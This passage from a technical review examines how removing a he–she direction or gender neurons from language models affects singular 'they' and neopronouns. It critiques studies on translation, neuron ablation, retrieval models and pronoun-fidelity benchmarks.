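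When Manna and colleagues replaced "he" or "she" with a neutral form such as "they", the unedited translation models chose the masculine in 73% to 93% of cases in these three languages. So even before the edit, "they" mostly received the form that "she" received after it. When TowerInstruct translated into Italian, the masculine share for "they" was 76%, and the edit switched 74% of the feminine articles to masculine. The two figures come from different sets of sentences, but they suggest that the edit left "she" with little more influence than a pronoun that does not reveal gender.

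Some information about the pronoun's gender survived the edit. TowerInstruct still preferred the feminine article in about 26% of the Italian sentences with "she" and in 9.5% of the same sentences with "he". The two rates would be equal if that information had been lost completely. Much more survived in TowerPlus, where only 27% of feminine articles flipped even though the masculine share for "they" was 89%.

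These languages also traditionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so choosing it for "they" is partly grammatical convention. Like the picture experiment, this one had only two possible outcomes, because the researchers excluded phrases that are the same for both genders.

### When "they" is one of the options

In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, an earlier version of *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) ran a test that did allow a neutral pronoun. The small language model Qwen-1.8B had to fill a blank with a masculine, feminine or neutral pronoun in 1,200 sentences about people at work, such as a surgeon reassuring a patient.

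They had first asked the model to name the gender in sentences full of stereotypically masculine or feminine words. For each gender, they subtracted the average vector of the sentences the model treated as neutral from each sentence's vector, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the clearer cases. The difference between the two averages was their gender direction. They then projected it out at one layer, for every word of the text.

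After the projection, the neutral pronoun was the most probable on average, and the masculine and feminine pronouns were roughly equal to each other. Adding the direction back with one sign made "she" more likely, and adding it with the opposite sign made "he" more likely. Large additions of either sign made the neutral pronoun less likely.

This model did not shift toward "he" when "they" was available. Its result may well differ from the picture experiment's because the permitted answers were different, though the models and tasks were different too. This result is also consistent with "they" having a representation that the removal misses, because the model could still produce a neutral pronoun without the gender direction.

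It is unclear whether the projection made "they" more likely. Cyberey and colleagues plot averages only for edited versions of the model. For one sentence about a dietitian, they give the unedited model's probabilities as 0.5 for "she", 0.3 for "they" and 0.2 for "he", so "they" was already a plausible choice before the edit. The figures are also shares among the three pronouns, so the share for "they" could have risen even if all three became less likely relative to other words. The sentences do not state the person's gender, so the test does not show whether the model would keep using "they" for someone who uses that pronoun.

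### Neurons that carry more than gender

*GKnow* shows that pronouns can become less likely relative to other words in two edited text models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. It edits individual neurons instead of a direction. A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward layer that adds its own fixed vector to the representation, in an amount that depends on the text.

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze) finds gender neurons with prompts that ask for the gender of someone described by a stereotype, such as "the nurturing person". The method raises each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and adds up how strongly the probability of the stereotypical answer responds at each step. It then switches off the neurons with the highest totals.

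The table gives Llama's results on prompts involving stereotypes. Each row shows the shares of three possible answers, which add up to 100%.

| Edit | Stereotypical gender | Opposite gender | "They" or "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| 10 neurons set to zero | 63.6% | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| 50 neurons set to zero | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| 10 neurons set to their average | 66.5% | 28.7% | 4.8% |
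| 50 neurons set to their average | 61.5% | 31.2% | 7.3% |
| 50 random neurons set to zero | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |

The rise in the last column, from 3.4% to 29.2%, may not reflect any increase in "they". The column combines two neutral answers, "they" for prompts that call for a pronoun and "person" for prompts that call for a gender, and *GKnow* does not report "they" separately before and after the edit. If the two kinds of prompt are about equally common, "person" could account for the entire rise by gaining about 52 points on the gender prompts. This is plausible because the neurons came from gender prompts.

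Most of the rise also depends on setting the neurons to zero. Setting the same 50 neurons to their average increased the neutral share by 3.9 points, compared with 25.7 points for zero. In Olmo, however, using the average reduced the share of the correct answer from 90.1% to 57.5% on prompts that state a gender, such as one about a woman that should continue with "she".

In a separate count, *GKnow* lists Olmo's ten most probable next words for prompts with stereotyped subjects, before and after five neurons are set to zero, and sorts them by part of speech. Out of 780 words in each list, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344 and adverbs from 44 to 80.

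This count groups "they" with "he", "she" and "it", so it doesn't show how the edit affected "they". The verbs may also be less out of place than they seem. Of the 41 templates for pronoun prompts, 30 are unfinished tag questions, such as a statement that the nurse helped you, followed by "didn't". The expected next word is "she", but "didn't ask for anything" is also grammatical. The edit may therefore have made the model less likely to complete the sentence as a question.

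The templates also disadvantage "they", as the singular verbs did in Dev and colleagues' test of BERT. About two thirds of the tag questions end in "isn't" or "doesn't", which don't agree with "they". A fairer template would end in "because" or "didn't", which work equally well with all three pronouns.

### Losing gender or losing pronouns

The table shows that switching off 50 random neurons does not change Llama's answers. This rules out general damage from the size of the edit, but the chosen neurons could still affect something other than gender. When Veloso and Schütze switched off only neurons specific to the stereotype prompts, the model's preferred answers did not change. The effective neurons were therefore ones the model also uses for other gender-related predictions.

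At least one neuron in Olmo seems to promote pronouns in general. *GKnow* examined which words each neuron's vector makes more likely, and for this neuron the top words were "they", "he" and "she". The search had selected it for four kinds of pronoun prompt because the method looks for neurons that make the expected pronoun more likely. A neuron that makes every pronoun more likely does this for "she" too, so it scores well even if it carries no information about gender. If this neuron was among the five that Veloso and Schütze set to zero, one would expect a general loss of pronouns.

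One could avoid this by scoring neurons on the difference between "she" and "he". A neuron that raises both equally would then score zero, and switching off only the neurons that don't score zero would be a better test of removing gender.

The evidence for a loss of gender is therefore strongest in the translation experiment, where articles kept appearing and mainly the feminine ones changed. The picture experiment also suggests a loss of gender, but its control was weaker. In *GKnow*, the drop in pronouns looks more like damage to pronoun use, at least in part. The published shares combine masculine and feminine prompts, so they could also hide a shift toward "he". Before any edit, Olmo gave "he" a probability of 36% after stereotypically masculine subjects and "she" 9% after stereotypically feminine ones, so it already leaned masculine.

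To show what happens to "they", an experiment would need to report each pronoun's probability before and after the edit, not only its share among a few options. If "he" became more likely at the expense of "they", the edit would have pushed the model toward the masculine pole. If all the pronouns became less likely while verbs and adverbs became more likely, the edit would have removed more than gender.

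## Masking masculine and feminine neurons and measuring neutral wording

*GKnow* selected its neurons using masculine and feminine answers and counted anything else the model wrote as neutral. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) identifies a separate set of neurons for neutral wording. It then masks the masculine and feminine neurons and counts the neutral words that remain in the output.

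Their experiment is relevant to whether "neutral" is a midpoint between masculine and feminine or a separate feature. The worked example showed that only a word with a component of its own stays distinct from "he" and "she" after the projection.

### Two datasets with a neutral class

The smaller dataset, GCGender, has 4,176 sentences. It starts from sentences that ChatGPT wrote about men and women using stereotyped adjectives, which Cyberey and colleagues also used to fit their gender direction. A larger language model then wrote neutral versions of the gendered sentences. Its instructions covered more than pronouns: "emotional woman" became "sentimental person", and "bride" became "betrothed". They also specified a "gender-neutral and non-binary" result, without distinguishing the two terms.

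The larger dataset, InclusiveGender, has 8,600 sentences for each of the three classes, all written by GPT-4o. Each sentence contains one noun from the class and at least one matching pronoun. A typical neutral sentence is "The ad-person said they updated their project notes before the deadline." Such sentences are more useful for studying singular "they" because the pronoun refers to one person. However, they use "they" because the person's gender is unstated, not because it is the person's own pronoun.

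Two annotators checked 200 sentences from each dataset, and both judged that more than 95% matched their label.

### One class against the other two

You and colleagues select neurons by how active they are, whereas *GKnow* selected them by their effect on the answer. They run the sentences of each class through the model and compare each neuron's activity on one class with its activity on the other two combined. For the neutral class, the first of three measures is

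d = (μ_n − μ_rest) / √((σ_n² + σ_rest²) / 2)

Here μ_n is the neuron's average activation on neutral sentences, μ_rest is its average on masculine and feminine sentences together, and σ² is the variance in each group. The second measure compares the odds that the neuron is active at all. The third is the difference between the averages divided by μ_rest.

You and colleagues combine the three into one score. A neuron counts as neutral if this score is higher for the neutral class than for either gender and the neuron passes fixed thresholds. By default, d must reach 0.5 and the neuron's odds of being active must be about twice as high for the neutral class as for the other classes.

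This rule keeps neurons that only track the he–she line out of the neutral class. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1 on feminine sentences, 0 on masculine ones and 0.5 on neutral ones. Its average over the masculine and feminine sentences together is also 0.5, so d is 0 for the neutral class and the neuron would count as feminine. If "neutral" were only a midpoint between masculine and feminine, the method should find almost no neutral neurons.

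It did find some, but a neuron can pass this test just by responding to a particular word, and "they" and "person" are different words from "he" and "woman". On InclusiveGender, 78.4% of the selected neurons in Qwen 2.5 and 47.3% of those in Llama 3.1 were in the first six layers, across all three classes. You and colleagues conclude that models process gender early. Many of these neurons may instead detect individual words, before the model has done much to combine them with context. A neuron that responds to "they" in the sentence about the ad-person might respond just as strongly to "they" in a sentence about a football team, which would be easy to check. You and colleagues acknowledge that some selected neurons, especially the neutral ones, may not be specific to their class.

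### The keep-only test

The model rewrites a sentence in masculine, feminine or neutral form, first with all its neurons active and then with the neurons of the other two classes masked (switched off). For neutral rewrites, the masculine and feminine neurons are masked, which is the closest this study comes to removing gender.

You and colleagues then calculate the share of output words that are on a list of 112 neutral terms. They consider a method successful if the target share holds steady or rises while the other two shares fall. For comparison, they also select neurons with two older methods, sNeuron-TST (developed for writing styles) and LAPE (developed for finding neurons specific to one language).

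The table gives the results for neutral rewrites. The last three columns show the change in the share of neutral terms, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Share before masking | You and colleagues | sNeuron-TST | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | 14.19% | +0.22 | +3.40 | +5.81 |
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 22.44% | −0.31 | −10.42 | −0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | 6.43% | −0.01 | +1.61 | −1.05 |
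| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 10.12% | 0.00 | −1.16 | −0.46 |

No method fully met the criterion on GCGender, and You and colleagues say that none did for Llama's neutral rewrites in general. They suggest that GCGender has too few sentences to identify the neurons reliably. In Llama, the method selected very few neurons on that dataset, so a change of 0.00 may only reflect that the mask switched off almost no neurons.

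The reported effects are tiny. A gain of 0.22 percentage points is about one additional neutral term in every 450 words, and even that overstates the change, because Qwen averaged 2.08 neutral terms per response both before and after the masking. The share rose mainly because the responses became slightly shorter, from about 14.7 words to 14.4, judging by the published counts and shares.

Response length affects the older methods' results much more. sNeuron-TST gained 3.40 points in Qwen, but its responses were much shorter and had fewer neutral terms each, 1.82 instead of 2.08. In Llama on GCGender, the same method raised neutral terms per response from 1.69 to 4.09, but their share fell because the responses grew from about 17 words to about 46.

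The loss of 10.42 points reflects a real drop in neutral wording. Neutral terms fell from 2.35 to 1.59 per response, while masculine terms rose from 0.04 to 0.28 and feminine terms from 0.01 to 0.15. General damage to the model is at least as likely an explanation as a push toward the masculine pole, because sNeuron-TST selects the same number of neurons in every layer, whether or not that layer has much to do with gender.

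The third row also doesn't match the detailed results for Qwen on GCGender, which list shares of 8.99% for sNeuron-TST and 6.33% for LAPE. Compared with the unedited share of 6.43%, these are changes of +2.56 and −0.10, not the published +1.61 and −1.05.

### How much the masking removes

Masking masculine and feminine neurons left neutral wording almost unchanged. It is unclear whether the mask removed gender, so this result is not good evidence of a separate neutral feature.

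Both runs include an instruction to write neutrally, and the unedited models already followed it, so the masking had little gendered wording to remove. In the InclusiveGender test, Qwen wrote 0.14 masculine terms per response before the masking and 0.13 after. The test therefore shows that a model can still write neutrally when asked, but not whether it would choose "they" without being asked or keep using "they" for someone after the text has given that as their pronoun.

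The masculine rewrites are a better check because their mask switches off the feminine neurons as well as the neutral ones. For Llama on InclusiveGender, the summary of results reports that feminine terms fell by 0.65 points, but the detailed results show that they rose from 0.89% to 1.54%, or from 0.11 to 0.19 terms per response. On GCGender, the feminine share did fall, from 1.18% to 0.80%. If masking the feminine neurons does not reliably reduce feminine words, the continued use of "they" under a similar mask is weak evidence about whether "they" depends on gender.

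You and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, although *GKnow* included one. They did vary the selection thresholds for feminine rewrites on GCGender. The default thresholds raised the share of feminine terms by 0.07 points, while the other settings changed it by between −0.22 and +0.08 points. An effect of a few hundredths of a point could therefore reverse with a slightly different threshold.

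The human ratings are more favourable. Two graduate students rated 200 rewrites without knowing which came from the masked model. The share that correctly expressed the target gender rose from 85.4% to 99.0% according to one rater, and from 86.9% to 94.4% according to the other. One rater judged that the masked model preserved meaning slightly more often than the unedited model, but the other judged that it did so less often (85.9%, down from 93.4%).

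This improvement is much larger than the change in word counts. Raters can notice a mixed result that hardly affects a count, such as an unedited feminine rewrite that kept the neutral "police" but changed the pronoun to "she". However, the published ratings combine all three targets, so the improvement may come entirely from masculine and feminine rewrites.

The published examples of neutral rewrites are mixed. Given a sentence about a chairwoman and her decision, the unedited model avoided a pronoun, while the masked model wrote "The chairperson announced their decision". In another, the masked model wrote, ungrammatically, that a firefighter "rescued the child escape".

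### What the neutral class contains

The list of neutral terms has five pronoun forms: "they", "them", "their", "theirs" and "themselves". It omits "themself", although InclusiveGender uses it. Most of the other entries are nouns, such as "firefighter", "manager", "student", "child" and "members". The list contains no neopronouns or nonbinary identity terms.

In one of the published rewrites, the unedited model changed a sentence about a fireman to "The firefighter rescued the child and carried them to safety." The neutral terms here are "firefighter", "child" and "them", but "child" was already in the original, and "them" refers to the child rather than the firefighter. If a mask made "they" less common and "firefighter" more common, the total number of neutral terms could stay the same.

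The neutral class therefore consists of words that leave gender unstated, including singular "they". It does not specifically represent nonbinary people, and its results cannot show how a mask affects "they" alone, let alone "xe" or "genderqueer".

### Neutral documents in a search engine

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) compares the three classes more directly, using texts that are nearly identical except for their gendered words. It examines five small search models that turn a query and a document into one vector each and use the dot product of the two vectors as the document's relevance score.

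The texts come from the dataset described in *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022). It contains 118 queries that mention no gender, such as "how to become ceo". Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version. For example, one document's title is about what enables "some men", "some women" or "some people" to become CEOs, depending on the version.

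The neutral words are "people", "person", "partner", "parent", "parental", "you", "their" and "them". Here too, neutral means that the text gives no gender. Krieg and colleagues say they left out other genders partly because English lacks the vocabulary for them. That reason is odd, because people typed thousands of such words into the Gender Census.

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of a model cause the differences in score. They ran the lower-scoring version of a document, replaced one component's output with its output for the higher-scoring version, and measured how much the score changed. They did this for masculine and neutral versions, feminine and neutral versions, and masculine and feminine versions.

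The differences began in the input vectors of the gendered words and reached the final document vector through a few late attention heads. The same heads were involved in all three comparisons, and only the strength of their effects varied. MiniLM was the exception, with more heads that each had a weaker effect.

A head's output is a vector, so one head can carry the difference between "men" and "women" in one direction and the difference between "men" and "people" in another. Switching off the head removes both differences, while a projection could remove one and leave the other. The shared heads therefore don't show that "neutral" lies on the same line as masculine and feminine.

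Chen and colleagues next replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset. The score differences shrank in all three comparisons, most of all between masculine and feminine versions. The largest differences involving neutral versions did not shrink. In those cases the neutral word also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in a query about whether a partner is too tall. They infer that the same heads also match words in the document to words in the query. In support, they found that the heads attended more to matching words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. When they excluded documents that shared a neutral word with the query, the ablation reduced the score differences more evenly.

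This explanation seems incomplete, because if these heads did all the word matching, switching them off should also have removed the advantage of "partner". Other components probably match words too. Even so, the largest differences seem to have more to do with shared vocabulary than with gender.

### Midpoint or separate feature

An appendix to the same study has the most direct evidence on whether "neutral" is a midpoint. Call the scores of the three versions s_m, s_f and s_n. If the neutral document's vector were exactly halfway between the other two, the dot product would give

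s_m − s_n = −(s_f − s_n)

If the neutral version always scored midway between the masculine and feminine versions, the two gendered versions' differences from it would have a correlation of −1 across documents. Chen and colleagues instead found correlations between +0.83 and +0.89 in the five models. Both gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the feminine version usually scored lower than the masculine.

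Some positive correlation is automatic, because both differences subtract the same neutral score. If the three scores varied independently and by equal amounts around a common level for each document, the correlation would be 0.5, but the observed correlations are well above that. If the two differences vary by about the same amount, these correlations imply that the gap between the neutral score and the midpoint of the masculine and feminine scores varies three to four times as much as half the gap between those two scores, so neutral documents are well off the masculine–feminine line.

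But neutral wording may be off the line only because it uses different words, such as "people" instead of "men" or "women", which would not make "neutral" a third gender. The neutral version also matches a query containing "partner" better than either gendered version does, and the correlations may include many such cases. Recalculating them without the documents that share a neutral word with the query would show how much of the effect comes from matching words.

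A score along a single gender direction is not enough to tell whether a model represents neutral wording as a midpoint between masculine and feminine or as a separate feature. Cyberey and colleagues found that gender-neutral first names generally had the smallest components along their gender direction, which fits both possibilities equally well.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of moving documents along each of the three directions by adding positive and negative multiples of that direction. Each direction is the average difference between two versions. At the final-layer heads, the sign determined which version gained. On the masculine–feminine direction, for example, one sign favoured feminine documents and the other favoured masculine ones. At the input vectors, both signs reduced the difference between the two versions.

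Chen and colleagues report the same contrast for the two directions that involve neutral documents. At the heads, a neutral document can gain or lose against a gendered one, depending on the sign. The effect at the input vectors is harder to interpret, and they say it may just be added noise. Adding the same large vector to "men" and "people" could obscure the difference between them, whichever way the vector points.

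The masculine-minus-neutral and feminine-minus-neutral directions could show more simply whether "neutral" is a midpoint. If it is, the two directions should point opposite ways, with a cosine of −1. A positive cosine would mean that "neutral" is far from the midpoint. In the worked example, the invented vectors for "he", "she" and "they" give a cosine of 0.67, even though "they" falls between the other two when projected onto the he–she line.

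A word can also be off the line and still lean toward one end of it. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, the model RoBERTa suggested replacements for hidden words in general fiction. When the hidden word was "person" or "people", 52.4% of the suggestions were neutral. For "man", 41.7% were masculine, and for "woman", 34.3% were feminine. The suggestions therefore matched the hidden word's category more often for neutral nouns than for gendered ones. Suggestions for the neutral nouns still had the masculine lean mentioned earlier, with 14.9% masculine and 7.5% feminine.

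In Bolukbasi and colleagues' example of a search engine ranking John's and Mary's web pages, projecting out the masculine–feminine direction could make the two pages rank equally. A third student's page, written with "they", might still rank above or below both, depending on the words in the query. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Chen and colleagues did not test a projection.

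## How language models keep track of a stated "they"

In most of the tests so far, "they" left a person's gender unstated. When "they" is someone's own pronoun, a model has to learn it from the text and use it again later. Suppose a text says that a technician thought "they" were having a bad day, and then that a customer felt energetic because "she" had slept well. The next sentence returns to the technician but leaves the pronoun blank. The right answer is "they", but "she" is the most recent pronoun and "he" is the stereotypical one for a technician.

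Removing the he–she direction should weaken the stereotype, but how it affects the stated "they" depends on how the model links that pronoun to the technician.

### One person with declared pronouns

The task is easier with only one person. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) gave models a name and that person's pronouns, then a sentence with a blank. The models filled the blank from a list of eleven pronouns, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. Across 19 models, accuracy averaged 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for eight neopronouns. In 2025, *Do They Understand Them?* repeated the test, renamed MISGENDERED+, on five newer models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

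| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models, 2023 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 34.2 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 |

Four of the five newer models did better on "they" than on "he". DeepSeek-V3's scores are weak evidence about how it handles pronouns, because a model that fails on "he" probably has trouble with the task itself. With a few solved examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.9% on "he", 99.7% on "they" and 92.6% on "xe". These models are more than a year old, and current ones probably do at least as well on such a simple task.

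The 2023 average for "they" combines very different scores. OPT-6.7B was already right 94.2% of the time and LLaMA-7B 92.5%, while the smallest OPT model was right 21.2% of the time. On neopronouns, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B scored only 11.9% and 16.5%, so models have since improved more on neopronouns than on "they".

Part of the change could come from how the tests score answers. Hossain and colleagues compared the model's scores for a fixed set of options, while the newer test appears to have scored answers the models wrote. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) ran both kinds of test on the same material and found that the results conflicted on 20.2% of instances. That is a lot, but too little to explain all of the rise from 14.1% to 96% or more on "xe".

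MISGENDERED+ also reversed the task, asking whether the person in a sentence was male, female or non-binary. When the sentence used a neopronoun, GPT-4o chose "non-binary" 99.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 99.5% of the time with female names but only 70.1% with male names. The question is flawed because pronouns do not determine a person's gender, and the published results include no separate score for "they". A model could also reach "non-binary" by elimination. Still, a model that ignored "xe" would be unlikely to answer so consistently.

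Tests that use blanks or pronoun declarations are artificial, and models do worse when they rewrite ordinary prose. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had 100 native English speakers write 640 short texts, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite them in a journalistic or humorous style. The models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time when a text used "he" or "she", but often introduced "he" or "she" in line with gender stereotypes when the text used "they" or no pronoun.

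One text used "they" for a Mrs. Thompson. GPT-4o wrote "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" in a quotation from the text. "Mrs." is a strong cue for "she", but the result still shows that a model can repeat "they" without using it as the person's pronoun.

Kotek and colleagues also found that Gemini sometimes treated a singular "they" as plural. It referred to one roofer as "these guys" and to Mr. Jackson as "the Jacksons". A test of removing a he–she direction should count such errors separately, because they concern number rather than gender.

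### Why rarity is not the whole explanation

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models keep using a person's stated pronoun when the text also mentions someone else. Its dataset, RUFF, introduces a person by occupation with "he", "she", "they" or "xe", then inserts up to five sentences about another person who uses a different pronoun. Two people who each answered 600 examples were right 99.8% of the time. A single sentence about someone else reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

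When the text mentioned only one person, the models did best on "he", followed by "she", and worse on "they" and "xe". BERT-large scored 78% on "xe" and 60% on "they". Most other models that process text in both directions also did better on "xe" than on "they", as did next-word prediction models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more. LLaMA-13B reached 96% on "xe".

If rarity alone caused the errors, models should always make more of them with "xe" than with singular "they". Hossain and colleagues found "they" in 769 million documents of C4, a large collection of web text, and "xe" in 2.5 million. Most uses of "they" are probably plural, but singular "they" must still be far more common than the pronoun "xe".

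One likely reason is that "they" is also a plural pronoun. A model may assign "they" a lower probability after "the technician said that" because "they" could introduce several people, whereas "xe" has no plural use. Gautam and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the models reflect people's difficulty processing singular "they" when it refers to a definite, specific person.

Hossain and colleagues' neopronoun results also suggest that a string's other uses can hurt accuracy more than its rarity, though the comparison covers only eight words. "Thon", "xe" and "ze" appeared in the fewest C4 documents, between 1.8 and 2.5 million each, but had the highest accuracy, between 9.5% and 18.1%. "Co" appeared in 172 million documents, often as an abbreviation, and reached only 2.1%. "E" appeared in 249 million and reached 5.9%.

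A pronoun's rarity still matters, as every OPT and Pythia model with fewer than 2.7 billion parameters scored below chance on "xe" in RUFF. But a larger model may copy an unfamiliar pronoun from the text more easily than it uses a familiar one, such as "they", in an unusual way. If so, removing a he–she direction could affect "xe" and singular "they" differently, even within one model.

### Three ways to choose the pronoun

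Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models arrive at an answer. They considered three mechanisms:

- **Binding:** the model stores the technician and "they" together and retrieves the pair.
- **Recency:** the model repeats the latest pronoun, which is the customer's "she".
- **Stereotype:** the model uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, usually "he".

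They tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on RUFF texts with "he", "she" and "they". They left out "xe" because models usually split neopronouns into several tokens, so their findings may not apply to it. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models, first on texts without a second person and then on texts with one.

| Model | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.6 → 33.3 | 61.1 → 24.4 | 100.0 → 97.0 |
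| OLMo-2-7B | 98.2 → 98.8 | 79.6 → 33.3 | 30.7 → 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.4 → 90.5 | 53.3 → 34.5 | 13.3 → 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.8 → 88.7 | 90.4 → 71.4 | 94.6 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0 → 51.2 | 90.4 → 33.3 | 89.8 → 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.4 → 78.0 | 97.6 → 84.5 | 85.5 → 83.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B scores very well on "they", but probably because it defaults to that answer when a text mentions two people, since it gets most of the "he" and "she" texts wrong. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are instead biased toward "he". Only models that do well on all three pronouns, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-72B, are clearly tracking who uses which. If removing a he–she direction left Llama-3.1-8B at 97% on "they", that would therefore be weak evidence that information about the stated pronoun had survived.

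### Swapping parts of two representations

Trinley and colleagues looked for each mechanism inside six of the smaller models by copying part of the model's representation of one text into its representation of another. Suppose the first text has a technician who uses "they" and a customer who uses "he", and the second has only a technician, who uses "she". The researchers run the model on both texts and pause at one layer, at the position where the model is about to answer. They then replace part of the first text's vector with the same part of the second's and let the model finish.

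The method learns by training which subspace of the vector to overwrite. It rotates the vector so that the subspace's directions become separate coordinates, replaces those coordinates with another text's, and rotates the vector back. A projection is similar, but it deletes the coordinates instead of replacing them. If the subspace contains the technician's stated pronoun, the answer should change from "they" to "she", even though "she" doesn't appear in the first text.

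The score is how often intervening on a subspace changes the answer as the mechanism predicts. In an initial search for the best layer, Gemma-2-9B scored 100% for binding, 100% for recency and 90% for stereotype, while OLMo-2-1B scored 78%, 78% and 60%. After full training on texts designed to separate the mechanisms, scores ranged from 25% to 100% across models and datasets. Because training searches for directions that produce the desired change, a high score does not prove that the model relies on those directions when nobody intervenes.

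Trinley and colleagues tested whether the three subspaces were distinct by applying each one, without further training, to three sets of texts. In OLMo-2-13B, the binding subspace scored 54%, 56% and 80%, and the stereotype subspace scored almost the same (54%, 61% and 82%). The recency subspace scored 73%, 75% and 58%. Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding and stereotype behave as one overlapping subspace, while recency is separate.

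This is the most important finding for removing a he–she direction, but the evidence is indirect. Two different subspaces could have similar scores, and in Gemma-2-9B the scores were less alike, at 26%, 51% and 44% for binding and 14%, 70% and 70% for stereotype. Measuring the angles between the two subspaces would show more directly how much they overlap.

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that carry the pronoun to the answer. Some heads seemed to retrieve the occupation and its pronoun as a unit. Setting 11 of them to zero reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 80% to 16%, while zeroing 11 random heads had no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, zeroing the chosen heads reduced accuracy no more than zeroing random ones.

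Other heads copied the latest pronoun. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing just one of these heads raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, so the copying had been causing errors. Each of these tests used only 50 texts.

Trinley and colleagues propose that binding and stereotype share the first group of heads, which would explain the overlap. But in their published example the technician uses "he", which is also the stereotypical pronoun. A head that helps the model answer "he" there could carry either the stated pronoun or the stereotype. Repeating the test only with technicians who use "they" or "she" would separate the two.

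### What the 91 to 99.5% means

Trinley and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula that gives each possible answer a a score:

score(a) = w_G[a = g] + w_R(r)[a = r] + w_S(s)[a = s]

Here g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype favour, respectively. Each bracket is 1 if the answer a matches its pronoun and 0 otherwise. In the opening example, "they" gets the binding weight w_G, "she" gets the recency weight for "she", and "he" gets the stereotype weight for "he". The formula then converts these scores into probabilities.

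The predicted probabilities matched those of the ten models with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. The claim that the mixture explains 91 to 99.5% of behaviour is based on these scores, which don't measure the percentage of answers the formula predicts correctly. High scores are also easier to reach than they may seem. If a model gave the three pronouns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, a formula that always predicted one third for each would score about 0.95.

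Dropping binding from the formula barely changed the fit, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, but that is hard to reconcile with the best models' accuracy. When a text mentions a second person, the most recent pronoun is always wrong, and an occupation's usual pronoun can be right for only one of the three pronouns. Qwen2.5-72B still scored between 78% and 85% on each, so it must have used the stated pronoun. Binding may seem less important in the formula because the formula was fitted to answers given after representations were swapped.

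### What a removal could do to the technician's "they"

If a stated pronoun and a stereotype share a subspace, removing stereotypes could also remove the information that the technician uses "they". Trinley and colleagues did not test any removal, so this is an inference. The outcome should depend on how much of the subspace the method deletes.

If the shared subspace resembles the worked example, deleting only the he–she direction merges "he" with "she" but keeps "they" distinct. The model could then still link the technician to "they", but it might lose track of whether the customer uses "he" or "she". The removal would then harm people with a stated "he" or "she" more than it would harm the technician.

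Deleting the whole subspace would merge all three pronouns. The model would lose the technician's "they" along with the stereotypical "he", but the effect of recency, which is separate, would remain, so the model would tend to answer "she", the customer's pronoun. Someone who tested only this text might conclude that the removal had pushed "they" toward the feminine pole. Changing the customer's pronoun to "he" would reveal the mistake, because the model would then tend to answer "he" for the technician.

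The direction could also be computed from occupations instead of pronouns, for example as the difference between sentences about technicians and sentences about nurses. Trinley and colleagues list the pronoun each model prefers for 60 occupations when the text gives no other information. OLMo-2-1B prefers "he" for all of them, including nurses, so its apparent stereotype is a general default. Llama-3.1-70B prefers "they" for most occupations, including technicians, and "she" for nurses. In that model, a direction from nurses to technicians might run from "she" to "they", and deleting it could directly damage the model's tracking of a stated "they".

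Removing the he–she direction could also improve accuracy on a declared "they", if it weakened the association between names and gender without affecting the declared pronoun. In Hossain and colleagues' 2023 test, models used a declared "they" correctly for 38.3% of people with unisex names, but for only 27.3% with female names and 28.3% with male names. The gender associated with a name seems to have made models less likely to follow the declaration. However, the unisex names include words such as "Freedom" and "Britain", so gender may not be the only reason for the gap.

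Models that write out their reasoning might be less vulnerable, because they can restate a person's pronoun just before they need it. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions trained on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy rose by a relative 31% across six tests of pronoun use and interpretation, although mentioning another person still made the task harder.

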